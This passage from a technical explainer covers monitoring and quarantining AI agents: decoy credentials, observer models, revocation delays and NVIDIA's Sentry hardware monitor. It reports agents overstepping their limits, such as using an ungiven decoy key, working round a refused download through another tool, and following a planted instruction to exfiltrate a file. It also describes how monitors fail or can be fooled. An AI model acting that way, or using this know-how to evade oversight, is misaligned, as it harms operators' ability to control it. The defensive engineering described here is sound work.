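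Legitimate agents can also fall for a decoy. In a later trial, Ghifiardi ran several attacking agents alongside one with a legitimate job. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it visited the debug page, chose the decoy key it found there and lost its access. In another trial, a legitimate agent using a different model saw the decoy and left it alone.

In the first case, nobody had hijacked the agent, but it had overreached by using a key that nobody had given it. The alert was therefore a false alarm for an operator looking only for hijacking, but not for one who also wanted to detect overreach. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence, and keeping the response narrow and reversible. His gateway blocked only the client that had used the decoy, for 15 minutes.

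The experiments used one artificial service and two small models run locally. In the 60-session comparison, the prompt specified where the agent should look. Larger models might recognize a decoy more often or be less likely to use a stray key.

Decoys can also go into the model's prompt. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and shows the model only fakes. If a fake appears in the model's answer, the model is leaking something presented to it as a secret. The prototype doesn't cover credentials that leave in the arguments of a tool call, which is the more likely route for a coding agent. A gateway that substitutes credentials could help detect those leaks, because it can already recognize its own placeholders. If the placeholder for the package registry appeared in a request to another site, the gateway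 could raise an alarm as well as refuse the request.

### A second model as observer

Kernel traces show what happened but not why. When a shell process writes a file, the record looks the same whether the agent is tidying code or adding a backdoor. A log of prompts and tool calls can show why the agent acted, but it misses what subprocesses do.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a record of an agent's exchanges with its model and a record of its actions on the system. It uses eBPF to read the exchanges where the encryption library handles them as plain text. It also records the processes that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. It links each action to a model reply by tracing the process back to the agent, looking for actions within 100–500 milliseconds of the reply, and matching file names, addresses or commands that appear in both.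 A second model reads the combined record and reports anything suspicious, with its reasons.

In one test, a coding agent building a program followed a planted instruction on a web page to read a system file and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the observer model flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated task. In another test, the observer detected an agent repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. A refusal counter might have ranked the second agent as more dangerous.

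Zheng and colleagues built these cases themselves, and they report no detection rate or false alarm rate. They ran three programming jobs three times each with and without AgentSight, and the jobs took 0.4–4.9% longer with it, or 2.9% on average. These figures don't include the cost of the observer model's calls. The observer runs separately from the agent and doesn't hold up its actions, so it can detect a theft but not prevent it.

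An observer model can make mistakes, as Anthropic's reviewer did, and it may read text that an attacker wrote. NVIDIA's rule about anomaly scores should also apply to the observer model's verdicts, so that a favorable verdict never adds permissions.

### One ambiguous trace

Suppose the failing test on the laptop needs a sample file from files.example.org, a site that the policy doesn't list. The developer has also given the agent a tool called `fetch_page` for reading documentation. It runs outside the sandbox, and its rule doesn't restrict which sites it can open. The log shows:

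```
10:02:11  run_command  download files.example.org/sample.json  refused: site not listed
10:02:14  run_command  download files.example.org/sample.json  refused: site not listed
10:02:40  fetch_page   [address omitted in summary]            allowed
```

The second entry looks like a normal retry, with the same tool and address after a gap of three seconds, as if the agent were dealing with a network fault. The retry was pointless because the refusal had given a reason, but it was harmless.

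The third entry has several possible explanations. The agent may have opened a page that describes the file's format so it could write its own sample in the project folder. This workaround is permitted and common. When Davidovich and colleagues repeated two tasks 100 times each under the strict policy, 97% of the extra cost came from agents building tools from source or finding substitute data after a block. Alternatively, the agent may have used `fetch_page` to get the refused file itself. Or the `fetch_page` call may be harmless, while a program in the sandbox has reached the site by a route the supervisor doesn't control.

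| Signal | Substitute from a permitted source | Refused file through another tool | Connection past the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Two | Two | Two |
| Order of tool calls | As above | As above | As above |
| Address given to `fetch_page` | A documentation page | files.example.org/sample.json | A documentation page |
| Network records kept outside the sandbox | The tool contacts the documentation site | The tool contacts files.example.org | The sandbox itself contacts files.example.org |
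| Origin of the sample file | A script in the project | The tool's reply | A download that no log explains |

The first two rows can't separate the cases. Neither a refusal counter nor a baseline of tool names would help, and Zavrak's metadata classifier would have the same difficulty. The address distinguishes the first case from the second. The model's text just before the call may also help, for instance if it mentions writing a sample by hand, but the address and the file's origin are better evidence because they record what happened.

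The second case is common enough to plan for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of assigned tasks, at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies this kind of overreach with tests that always leave a permitted way to finish the task, which separates avoidable overreach from cases where the policy makes the task impossible. An operator can make the same distinction in this trace by checking whether the agent could have written the sample from the documentation, without the refused file.

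Even then, the enforcement point followed its rules, and the broad rule for `fetch_page` is partly at fault. For a harmless sample file, it is probably enough to pause the tool, ask the developer and restrict the tool to documentation sites. If the agent had obtained a customer database the same way, the operator would have good reason to cut the agent off at once.

In the third case, the operator should quarantine the agent even though the file is harmless, because the sandbox has a connection that the supervisor didn't make. The next program to use that connection could send out the source code.

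## Quarantine: what is cut off, in what order and how fast

When a sandbox has a connection that the supervisor did not make, the operator has to act before knowing the cause, while preserving any evidence that might reveal it.

A full quarantine removes the agent's network and storage access, credentials, processor time and contact with other agents. The operator keeps the logs and the contents of the agent's memory and disk. A partial quarantine might remove only the network access or only the credentials.

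*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines "containment", a broader term than quarantine, as preventing an incident from expanding. It suggests that software could automatically move a compromised machine to an isolated network or halt an infected container, and that staff should also be able to take such steps by hand. Some security teams instead let an intruder continue inside a sandbox so they can watch. NIST warns that this can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access in the meantime. That risk is hard to justify with an agent that may already have a way out of its sandbox.

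### Freezing, isolating and killing

On Linux, an operator can stop an agent with the cgroup freezer, part of the kernel feature that also limits a container's memory and processor time. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2*, writing a 1 to a file named `cgroup.freeze` stops every process in the group and in any group below it, including the agent's subprocesses. This can take some time, so quarantine software should wait for the kernel to report that it has finished before recording the agent as stopped.

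The freezer pauses programs without letting them detect the pause. An older way to pause a program is to send it a signal, which some programs detect and react to. The Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer*, which covers an earlier version of the freezer, gives an example in which pausing and resuming a shell with signals makes it exit. An investigator would then lose the contents of the shell's memory.

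A frozen process starts running again if someone moves it to another group, so nothing the agent controls should have permission to move it. Its network connections stay open, and the kernel may still send data that the process handed over just before the freeze.

Isolating the agent means blocking its traffic at a point outside the sandbox. In OpenShell, the supervisor makes every permitted connection, so it can close them all and refuse new ones. The operator has to block any other connection in the host's firewall or on the network card. An isolated agent keeps running, and it may get errors, look for another route or delete files.

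| | Freeze | Isolate | Kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | The agent's processes | Its traffic | The agent's processes |
| What sets the speed | The kernel has to stop every process | The enforcement point has to apply a new rule | The kernel has to end every process |
| Evidence kept | Memory, disk and logs | The same, but the agent can still alter its memory and disk | Disk and logs |
| Work lost | Little, unless remote services drop the connections | Whatever needs the network | Everything not yet saved |

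If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the hypervisor can pause the whole machine and save a snapshot of its memory and disk. The snapshot also includes the kernel's memory, which matters if an attacker has taken over the kernel. Saving a snapshot is slower than a freeze. Writing 16 gigabytes of memory to a disk that accepts 2 gigabytes a second takes eight seconds, so the hypervisor should pause the machine first. The snapshot may contain keys and private data, so it needs the same protection as the original machine.

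The host can't read a confidential VM's memory, so investigators couldn't read an ordinary snapshot of it. They would depend more on records kept elsewhere, such as the external log in the *Airlock* design with two confidential VMs.

A reasonable order for a suspected boundary failure is:

1. Block the network from outside the sandbox, and have the gateway stop adding keys to requests.
2. Freeze the agent's processes, or pause its virtual machine.
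3. Revoke its credentials at the services that issued them, and hold its queued jobs, its messages and any agents it started.
4. Copy its memory and disk, and collect the logs.
5. Kill the processes and destroy the sandbox.

The network block comes first because data can still leave during a freeze. The freeze should follow immediately so that the agent can't react to the block. Revocation should start just as early, but it depends on other organizations' computers and may finish much later.

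### Why the stop button is not enough

The stop button in a harness does far less than this. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six open-source agent frameworks, which are libraries for building harnesses. In all six, at least one control let an action go ahead when a user would reasonably think it had stopped.

One cause is that a framework may run a tool in a separate thread that it can't interrupt. The tool can then send an email even after the user has cancelled the run and the framework has confirmed the cancellation. Another problem affected all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. If the model requested two actions in the same step and one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the pause, so part of a plan could be carried out before the user rejected it.

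In tests with live models, 215 of 1,200 runs had this second problem. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear, so it is probably rarer in everyday use. But Khan showed that a planted instruction could reliably cause it.

Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that every action with an external effect must pass through. After a run is cancelled, the gate blocks any further such actions from it. In the tests, the gate prevented every failure and added about a millisecond to each write, but it works only if no action can bypass it.

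### Graded responses

An agent that retries a refused download doesn't need a full quarantine. Some systems therefore choose from a range of responses according to the severity or number of violations.

*AgentCap* (2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each anomaly, including a refused request, multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Starting from 0.8, three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses write permission after the second anomaly. After the third, AgentCap revokes all its permissions and sandboxes it. An agent needs 79 normal results to make up for one anomaly.

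These defaults would suit a coding agent badly. Davidovich and colleagues' agents often ran into repeated refusals with no attacker involved, and many would probably have lost all their permissions under this scheme. An operator can choose a more tolerant setting. The designers tried 23, which sandboxed an agent after 1 to 10 anomalies. But no single count works for every signal, because a changed hash on the supervisor should trigger a full quarantine the first time.

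*Attestation is All You Need*, by Li and colleagues, describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS instead grades violations by severity, and it acts through Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on shared clusters.

| Violation | Response | What the agent still has |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limit processor time and memory | Files, network, credentials |
| Moderate | Remove access to shared storage | Network, credentials, processor time |
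| Severe | Suspend the job | Memory and credentials, but it can't run |
| Critical | End the job and revoke credentials | Nothing |

The first two levels leave the network open, so an agent could finish sending out a stolen key. They make more sense for an agent that uses too much memory or accesses the wrong folder. Even then, removing access to storage may not affect files the agent already has open, because Linux normally checks permission when a file is opened. The critical level destroys memory that investigators might need. An operator could avoid this by suspending the job and copying its memory before ending it.

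### What the delay consists of

A quarantine takes effect only after a monitor detects the violation, a person or a program decides what to do, and the system carries out the decision.

Many monitors check at fixed intervals. Suppose a monitor checks every *T* seconds and a violation is equally likely at any moment between two checks. The wait for the next check is then anywhere between 0 and *T*, and its mean is *T*/2. Adding the other parts gives:

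```
mean delay   =  T/2 + processing + decision + action
worst delay  =  T   + processing + decision + action
```

With checks every second, 10 milliseconds of processing, an automatic decision and 200 milliseconds to cut the agent off, the mean delay is about 0.7 seconds. If a person needs five minutes to decide, the mean delay is about five minutes, and checking ten times as often would save less than half a second. An enforcement point that checks each request before letting it through doesn't have to wait for the next check, but it can't check traffic that bypasses it.

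The damage during the delay depends on how fast the agent can send data. At 10 gigabits a second, it can send 625 megabytes in 500 milliseconds and 6.25 megabytes in 5 milliseconds. If each customer record takes up a kilobyte, that is 625,000 records and 6,250 records. A faster quarantine can therefore save most of a dataset. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia claims a speed of "milliseconds" for Sentry, but even that is too slow to save a 40-byte password, which takes only 32 nanoseconds to send.

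Slowing the agent down has the same effect as reacting sooner. With a limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing traffic, an agent could send 625 kilobytes in 500 milliseconds, a tenth of what it could send in 5 milliseconds at full speed. Few coding tasks need to upload faster than this limit allows. But *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a rate limit can't prevent a single action with serious consequences, such as deleting a database.

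### What AEGIS measured

AEGIS records an agent's system calls and, by default, checks them against its rules once a second. Li and colleagues tested it on a single server with four kinds of attack: instructions planted in shared research data, instructions planted in a temporary folder that several users' jobs could access, a compromised tool, and several agents passing stolen data between them. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all of them.

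For each of the four attacks, the median time to detection over three trials was between 500.13 and 500.27 milliseconds. Li and colleagues started each attack midway between two checks, which were one second apart. About 500 milliseconds of each result is therefore waiting time set by the test design, and only the remaining fraction of a millisecond reflects how fast AEGIS works. An attack that started just after a check would have gone undetected for almost a full second. Detection also took about half the interval at other settings, with 50.2 milliseconds for checks every 100 milliseconds and 5 seconds for checks every 10 seconds.

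Li and colleagues don't separately report how long Slurm took to suspend or end a job. The 500 milliseconds therefore cover only detection, and quarantine would take longer by an unknown amount.

The attacks sent medians of between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. These amounts are low because the test attacks were small, so they don't show that AEGIS responded quickly, and many access keys are short enough to fit in 50 bytes. AEGIS could check more often without using much processor time, since checking every 100 milliseconds used 0.44% of it, compared with 0.04% for checking every second.

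AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 ordinary actions, which is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms.

### How long a revoked credential still works

If an agent has only ever had placeholders for its credentials, it can't use the real ones as soon as the gateway stops adding them to its requests. If a real credential has left the sandbox, the operator has to revoke it at the service that issued it, and the revocation may not take effect immediately.

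Some services check a token with its issuer each time it is presented, so a revoked token soon stops working. Others accept any token with a valid signature until the expiry time written in it, even if it has been revoked. If such a token lasts an hour and the operator revokes it at a random moment, it keeps working for another 30 minutes on average. This is 3,600 times as long as the 500 milliseconds in the AEGIS tests. A five-minute token would reduce the average to two and a half minutes, but the agent's software would have to renew it more often.

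A service may also keep a copy of an earlier decision to accept a token. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this with eight gateways that stored agents' permissions. They distinguish six stages of a revocation:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
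5. Every gateway starts to refuse the credential and confirms this.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

Two receivers were each responsible for forwarding revocations to four gateways. The team let both receivers acknowledge and store a revocation, but blocked one from forwarding it. An operator watching the first four stages would have seen complete success. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 were assigned to the four gateways that never got the revocation, and those gateways let all 112 through.

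The researchers had decided in advance which gateways to cut off, so the result was the same in all 60 repetitions and doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice. The test does show that an acknowledgment from the receiver doesn't prove a credential has stopped working. In a further test, an AI agent chose its own actions after the revocation. With the same fault, 145 of those actions changed files or database records, compared with none when every gateway had confirmed the revocation.

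An operator should therefore wait for confirmation from each gateway, just as they should wait for the kernel's report on a freeze. Liu and colleagues also want evidence from the affected files or databases, because a gateway's confirmation could be wrong.

### What has already left the sandbox

Quarantine can't undo a request that another service has already carried out, and it may not stop work the agent has started elsewhere.

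*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where an agent's work continues after its process ends. The agent has put a job in a remote queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process end. All of this is genuine, but none of it covers the queued job, so a remote worker then takes the job and completes the reservation.

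Zhu and Wang propose that each provider block further actions that depend on the withdrawn permission and report what it accepted before the block. Their system then gives one of three results: nothing can still act, something can, or the evidence is insufficient. A missing reply counts as insufficient evidence, however long the operator waits. The system passed all 17 of the team's tests, but these didn't involve real providers, and many services offer no such reports. Shutting down a worker that the agent shares with others would also stop jobs that someone else has authorized.

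Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its work, may have their own credentials and run on other machines. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking a credential should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the agent in charge signal its sub-agents to shut down when it shuts down. A hijacked agent might never send that signal, so the paper's other measures matter more here, including a time limit after which an orphaned agent shuts itself down and a cap on how many sub-agents can run at once.

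Messages are harder still, because an agent can act on bad information without exceeding its own permissions. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system for this problem, also named *Airlock*, that works differently from the design with two confidential VMs. A service on each machine records which agent read which output, and passes on all messages and outside actions. When an alert identifies a bad output, a controller traces everything that has used it.

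The team compared this with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. They planted faulty data in 42 runs of multi-agent jobs and counted a run as clean if no action based on that data took effect after the alert. "Work kept" is the median share of unaffected work that was preserved without being redone.

| Response | Clean runs | Work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the flagged agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
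| Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine every agent that used the data | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block only the harmful actions those agents could take | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the flagged agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Emptying the queues wouldn't have helped much either, because in the team's measurements, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when a late alert came. The other 75 came from work that had not yet run.

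The last two rows differ less than they seem to, since the gap was small in matched runs and could have been chance. The narrower block did clearly better when bad data spread quickly, keeping all the unaffected work while quarantine kept 54%. In a smart-home test with a corrupted calendar, the narrower block stopped the wrong lamp commands from the agents that prepared the rooms, but let a separate assistant keep answering users' questions. That assistant answered five out of six correctly, whereas under quarantine it couldn't answer any. Quarantine is still the safer choice for an agent that may have escaped its sandbox, because a narrow block relies on the operator knowing every route the agent could use.

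The narrower block took a median of 0.18 seconds from the alert to confirmed containment, and 90% of runs took at most 0.55 seconds. These figures cover the step that the AEGIS tests left out, but they don't include detection, because the test software raised the alerts itself. Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't try to evade the system.

In tests with 63 agents across up to 63 simulated sites, the central controller couldn't keep up with the records, and at 63 sites it fell 52–91 seconds behind. Only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Still, the system reported that it couldn't confirm containment, and it didn't lift any restrictions early.

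### Who may lift a quarantine

Lifting a quarantine restores an agent's permissions, so NVIDIA's rule about anomaly scores applies. A lack of alerts isn't a sufficient reason to lift the quarantine, especially since a frozen agent produces no activity to detect.

A timer may be enough to end a narrow restriction, such as the 15-minute block that Ghifiardi's gateway placed on a client that used a decoy key. After a suspected boundary failure, a named person responsible for the affected systems should decide when to end the quarantine. That person should use controls that the agent can't reach, and ideally shouldn't be waiting for the agent's work.

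Responders need to know what caused the violation and that someone has fixed the cause. Logs from outside the sandbox should account for the agent's connections, its sub-agents and any jobs it left in queues. Responders also need to replace every credential the agent could have read. NIST also advises checking other possible targets, because an incident may continue there unnoticed if the search is superficial.

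If the agent is unfrozen, it continues from where it stopped, and its prompt may still contain the planted instruction. The disk may also contain changes that nobody has found. Rebuilding from a clean image avoids having to find them all. NIST recommends checking the image or backup for signs of compromise, then checking the rebuilt system before it goes back into use. After an attack by a highly skilled intruder whose methods remain partly unknown, even the hardware may need to be replaced.

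Going back to an earlier checkpoint has a different risk, because agents can repeat external actions they have already carried out. When Zhan and colleagues tested this feature in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, the agents repeated 25 such actions. Repeated payments or emails would be a new incident.

Some agents also keep notes between tasks, and a clean disk image doesn't help if the new agent loads the old notes. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) studies what happens when agents retrieve a withdrawn instruction from memory, including whether one agent's journal can lead another to repeat a dangerous action. It concludes that the effective place to stop such an instruction is where the agent reads it, so the operator has to clean the stored notes or keep the new agent from reading them.

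If the operator resumes the old conversation, the model needs an accurate account of the interruption. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a harness that told the model a user had denied a request, when a stop had closed the request before anyone answered. The paper recommends separate messages for an action that never ran and one that started but didn't finish. An agent that doesn't know the difference might skip a necessary step or repeat a payment.

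## A watchdog on separate hardware

If an agent escapes its sandbox and takes over the host, it also controls the firewall, monitoring tools and freezer that the operator would normally use to quarantine it. The operator then needs a monitor and an off switch that the host can't reach. Engineers built both on separate hardware long before AI agents existed, though for other purposes.

### The timer and the monitoring card

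A watchdog timer is a circuit that counts down while a computer runs. The computer's software has to restart the count at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit resets the computer. If the software normally restarts a ten-second count every two seconds, the reset comes 8 to 10 seconds after the software hangs.

The timer works even when the software it monitors has failed, but it triggers only if that software stops resetting it. A hijacked program that keeps resetting the timer will never trigger it.

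Copilot, a research prototype that Nick Petroni and colleagues described in 2004, looked for tampering instead. It ran on a card with its own processor, plugged into the computer it monitored. The card read the computer's memory through direct memory access (DMA), which doesn't involve the main processor. It repeatedly hashed parts of the kernel that should never change and compared the results with known values. In tests, Copilot detected 12 real rootkits (programs that alter the kernel to hide an intruder), each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the computer by less than 1%. It reported its findings to an administrator's machine and left the response to people.

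NVIDIA's Sentry, which is unrelated to the gVisor component of the same name, reads the host's memory from a separate card, as Copilot did, and can act on its own, like the timer. The card also carries the machine's network traffic, so Sentry can block a connection without resetting the machine.

### What NVIDIA has released

NVIDIA announced Sentry on September 28, 2026, as part of its Open Agent Safety Platform. In the press release, NVIDIA called OpenShell "now broadly available" but presented Sentry as part of a reference system design, a blueprint for building a machine from NVIDIA's parts.

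The OpenShell Reference Architecture followed on October 21. In it, models run on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, agents and their tools run on Vera CPUs, and monitoring runs on BlueField-4, NVIDIA's current DPU. NVIDIA says the architecture is available now, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026), but machines built from it may not be in use yet. In October, security companies were still adding support for it, and the banks BBVA and Santander were "exploring" it.

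Argus, the part of Sentry that reads the host's memory, is older and better documented than the rest. It has had installation guides for some time, and NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026) explains how to set it up on the previous card, BlueField-3.

In the full design, the agent and its harness run in OpenShell's sandbox on a Vera CPU, while the model runs on other machines. NVIDIA (2026) places BlueField-4 on the machine's only path to the model, so every prompt and reply passes through the card. OpenShell's supervisor checks the agent's requests first. Sentry then checks the traffic without relying on the supervisor's decision or anything the agent reports about itself.

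This position gives Sentry a simple way to halt an agent. If the card blocks the path to the model, the harness can't get another tool call and the loop stalls. But any program the agent has already started keeps running, because it doesn't need the model.

### Reading memory from outside

Argus has to interpret raw memory, which is a long row of bytes. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel on the host and applies a map of that version's data structures. The kernel's record of a process, for example, includes the process's number, its name and the address of another process's record. Argus can follow these addresses to rebuild the list of running processes without requesting it from the kernel.

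According to NVIDIA, Argus can also identify which files and network connections each process uses. It compares hashes of running programs and libraries with a list of expected values, and looks at the command-line arguments used to start each program. It reports ordinary changes as events and likely attacks as alerts.

Some of these checks suit coding agents poorly, for the reasons given earlier. Argus compares each container with a profile of normal behavior and can raise an alert whenever a bash shell starts. An operator could turn off the shell alert for the sandbox and keep it for the rest of the host, where an unexpected shell would be much more suspicious.

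NVIDIA's published guides show that the maps must match the host closely. According to the *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, version 3.1 supports only Linux on x86 processors, so it could not monitor a Vera CPU, which is an Arm chip. NVIDIA's later description of Argus includes Arm. The setup steps in the version 3.0 guide include downloading symbols for the host's kernel, which give the locations of the kernel's data structures, and turning off one of the processor's memory-addressing modes. An operator who updates the kernel should therefore check that Argus still reads it correctly.

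### Checking files and packets

Vault checks requests for files. The card presents remote storage to the host as a local file system, which the host uses through a standard driver. Each request therefore goes to the card, which can refuse it. Vault gets the identity of the requesting process from Argus and checks the process, the file and the action against a policy. It could let the test run read the project's files but not the customer records on the same storage.

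Vault reportedly depends on a single file interface, virtio-fs, so it doesn't cover object storage such as Amazon's S3, which programs use through web requests. Covering an agent that kept its data there would require a network rule instead. Vault also can't check requests to a disk attached directly to the host, because they never reach the card.

Flow is a library for writing packet rules that the card's network hardware carries out. A typical rule allows or drops a packet based on its addresses, its ports and whether it belongs to an open connection. These rules work on encrypted traffic because addresses and ports stay readable. But they can't distinguish GET from POST requests, so they can't enforce the earlier policy for the package registry.

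Sentry has a gateway called Tower for that. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a two-way proxy for agent traffic, built on the open-source proxy Envoy. According to an AI-generated summary attached to the description, Tower decrypts requests and checks them against rules for Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine. Tower can also use Argus's findings. For example, it might allow a request to the registry only if the container's hash matches an approved one and no unknown program is running inside the container.

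Sentry can also use specialized AI models to classify what agents send and receive. A classifier can check a message before letting it through, which delays the message, or check a copy afterwards, by which time a harmful message may already have gone through.

### One violation on a monitored server

Suppose the agent from the earlier examples is working on a Vera server, and a program it started has escaped the sandbox and opened a connection that bypasses the supervisor. The table shows how Sentry would probably respond. NVIDIA describes every step except those marked "Inferred", which follow from what the parts can do.

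| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host's kernel records the new process and its connection in memory | Normal behavior of Linux |
| 2 | Argus reads the records and identifies the program and the destination | NVIDIA |
| 3 | Argus finds that the program is not on the expected list and raises an alert | NVIDIA |
| 4 | Sentry links the process to an agent and chooses a response | Inferred |
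| 5 | Sentry uses Flow to add a rule against the traffic | Inferred |
| 6 | The card's hardware drops every packet that matches the rule | NVIDIA |
| 7 | The card stores a record of the event | NVIDIA |
| 8 | OpenShell freezes the agent, and other services revoke its credentials | Inferred |

Step 4 is hard because the program has left its container, so Sentry has to trace it back to an agent, perhaps through the process that started it. If Sentry can't do this, it may have to block the whole machine. NVIDIA says a single rack can hold more than 11,000 agent environments, so blocking one machine could interrupt many other agents' work.

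Choosing a response also takes time. The Argus guides describe exporting alerts to a company's existing security software, which could take seconds, or much longer if a person has to approve the response. NVIDIA says the newer components share findings and means of enforcement, so the decision could be made on the card. An operator would still need to choose which alerts trigger an automatic block.

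In step 5, blocking one address isn't enough, because the program can try another. Blocking everything except the supervisor's approved traffic would be safer, and having that rule in place from the start would be safest. The card would then drop the first packet, before Argus had read anything. This is default denial again, and it works without detection as long as the card can distinguish the supervisor's traffic from the rest of the host's.

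Without step 8, the program would keep running on the host after the network block. NVIDIA claims in its releases that Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* describes the response more narrowly as blocking an agent's access or interrupting its communication.

### What "milliseconds" could mean

NVIDIA claims that Sentry acts in milliseconds, but accounts differ on when that time starts. In the September press release, it starts when an agent attempts to move outside its software boundary. In Hardwareluxx's account, it starts once Sentry has found a violation, and an AI-generated summary on one of NVIDIA's October posts also links the figure to detection.

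The difference matters for anything that Sentry can detect only by reading memory. Suppose everything after detection takes 2 milliseconds. By the formula for delay in the previous section, reading the relevant records once a second would give a mean delay of about 502 milliseconds from the violation. To bring the mean down to 5 milliseconds, Argus would have to read them every 6 milliseconds. That may be possible, because Argus reads only small parts of memory, but NVIDIA's description doesn't give an interval.

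According to the same description, threat detection on BlueField-4 is up to 1,000 times faster than with "software-only agentless approaches", but it includes no detection time for either. A 1,000-fold speedup would cut a detection time of 30 seconds to 30 milliseconds, or one of five minutes to 300 milliseconds.

The claim is easier to believe for requests that have to pass through Tower. Tower holds each request while it checks the policy, so a refused request never leaves. The few milliseconds this takes are an ordinary delay for permitted traffic and give an attacker no extra time.

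The end of the interval is just as uncertain. It could be when Sentry decides to act, when the hardware drops its first packet, or when the agent's processes have stopped. NVIDIA repeated the claim in October without saying which it meant. The slowest step in a full quarantine may be one the card doesn't control. NVIDIA says a connection with software from ServiceNow lets a company revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. That is fast for a revocation but could be a thousand times as long as the time claimed for Sentry.

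Faster hardware also lets an agent send more data during each millisecond of delay. BlueField-4 can apply policies to traffic at up to 800 gigabits a second. One agent would rarely get all of that capacity, but if it did, it could send 500 megabytes in 5 milliseconds.

No one appears to have tested the claim independently. A useful test would use several kinds of violation, start them at random moments, and run many agents on the machine at once. It would measure until the last unauthorized packet had left, and report the slowest cases as well as the median. Without random start times, the result could be misleading, like the AEGIS figure of 500 milliseconds, which came mostly from the design of the test.

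### After an attacker takes the host

NVIDIA says that BlueField's monitoring and enforcement continue even if the host is compromised, and that attackers can't tamper with or bypass its policies. These claims are more convincing for enforcement than for monitoring.

Flow's rules are on the card, so an attacker can't change them just by controlling the host's kernel. If the card is the only way out of the machine, the attacker's packets still have to pass through it.

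Argus also runs outside the host, but it reads records that the host's kernel writes. An attacker who controls the kernel can falsify them, perhaps by giving a malicious program the identity of a permitted one. Copilot avoided part of this problem by checking for changes to the kernel itself, and Argus could detect some falsified records by comparing them with one another. Neither method covers everything an attacker might change.

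The host may also affect whether the card can read the host's memory at all. The host's operating system configures the IOMMU, the component that controls which memory a device can reach. According to the Argus guides, administrators should change an IOMMU setting if the card's reads fail. An attacker with control of the kernel could presumably change that setting too. In 2007, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska showed that software on some computers could make a card read different memory contents from those the processor was using.

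Vault has the same weakness because it uses Argus's findings to identify the process behind each request. If an attacker compromises the kernel, a rule that no program on the machine may open the customer records should still hold, but a rule that only the billing program may open them might not, because the attacker could pass off another program as the billing program. *Airlock*'s file rules have a similar gap, since the agent's kernel fills in the account name on each request.

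An operator should therefore base the most important limits on things the card can check by itself, such as a packet's destination. It also makes sense to treat a sudden loss of memory readings as a sign of failure, as a watchdog timer treats silence.

The card also needs protection from the agent. Tower processes messages that a hijacked agent may have written to exploit a flaw in it, and Argus interprets memory that an attacker may have altered. The guide for version 3.1 requires Argus to run with high privileges on the card so that it can read the whole host. If an attacker took over the card, they might be able to read the host's memory, decrypt its traffic and turn off its network rules. The card also falls far short of Anderson's third requirement, that it be small enough to verify, because it runs an operating system, a proxy and perhaps several AI models.

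NVIDIA supplies the CPU, the card and the software on both, as Hardwareluxx points out in its title, which means "NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA". Separate chips don't help if the same mistake affects both. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, recalls that the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container software that let attackers escape the container. An operator could reduce the risk of a shared flaw by using another company's firewall beyond the card.

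### What the card misses

NVIDIA says Sentry validates that an agent operates according to its "designed intent". The agent's conversation with the model passes through the card and usually includes the user's task, which provides some evidence of that intent. A monitor that reads only system calls lacks this evidence. But a classifier can still only estimate whether an unusual request serves the task, and the conversation may include text from an attacker.

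NVIDIA says agents often exceed their limits for ordinary reasons. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* lists blocked actions, bugs, missing tools, unclear instructions and long-running work among the causes. In the earlier trace with the refused sample file, the card could help detect which site the agent contacted, but it couldn't determine whether the developer would have approved.

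Encryption also limits what Tower can see. Tower can read a request only if it can decrypt the connection, which requires the program that made the connection to accept Tower's certificate in place of the website's. Some programs accept only a particular certificate and will fail unless the operator exempts them. A program may also encrypt the data itself before sending it, so the decrypted request would contain only an unreadable file. Flow can still block the destination when Tower can't read the contents.

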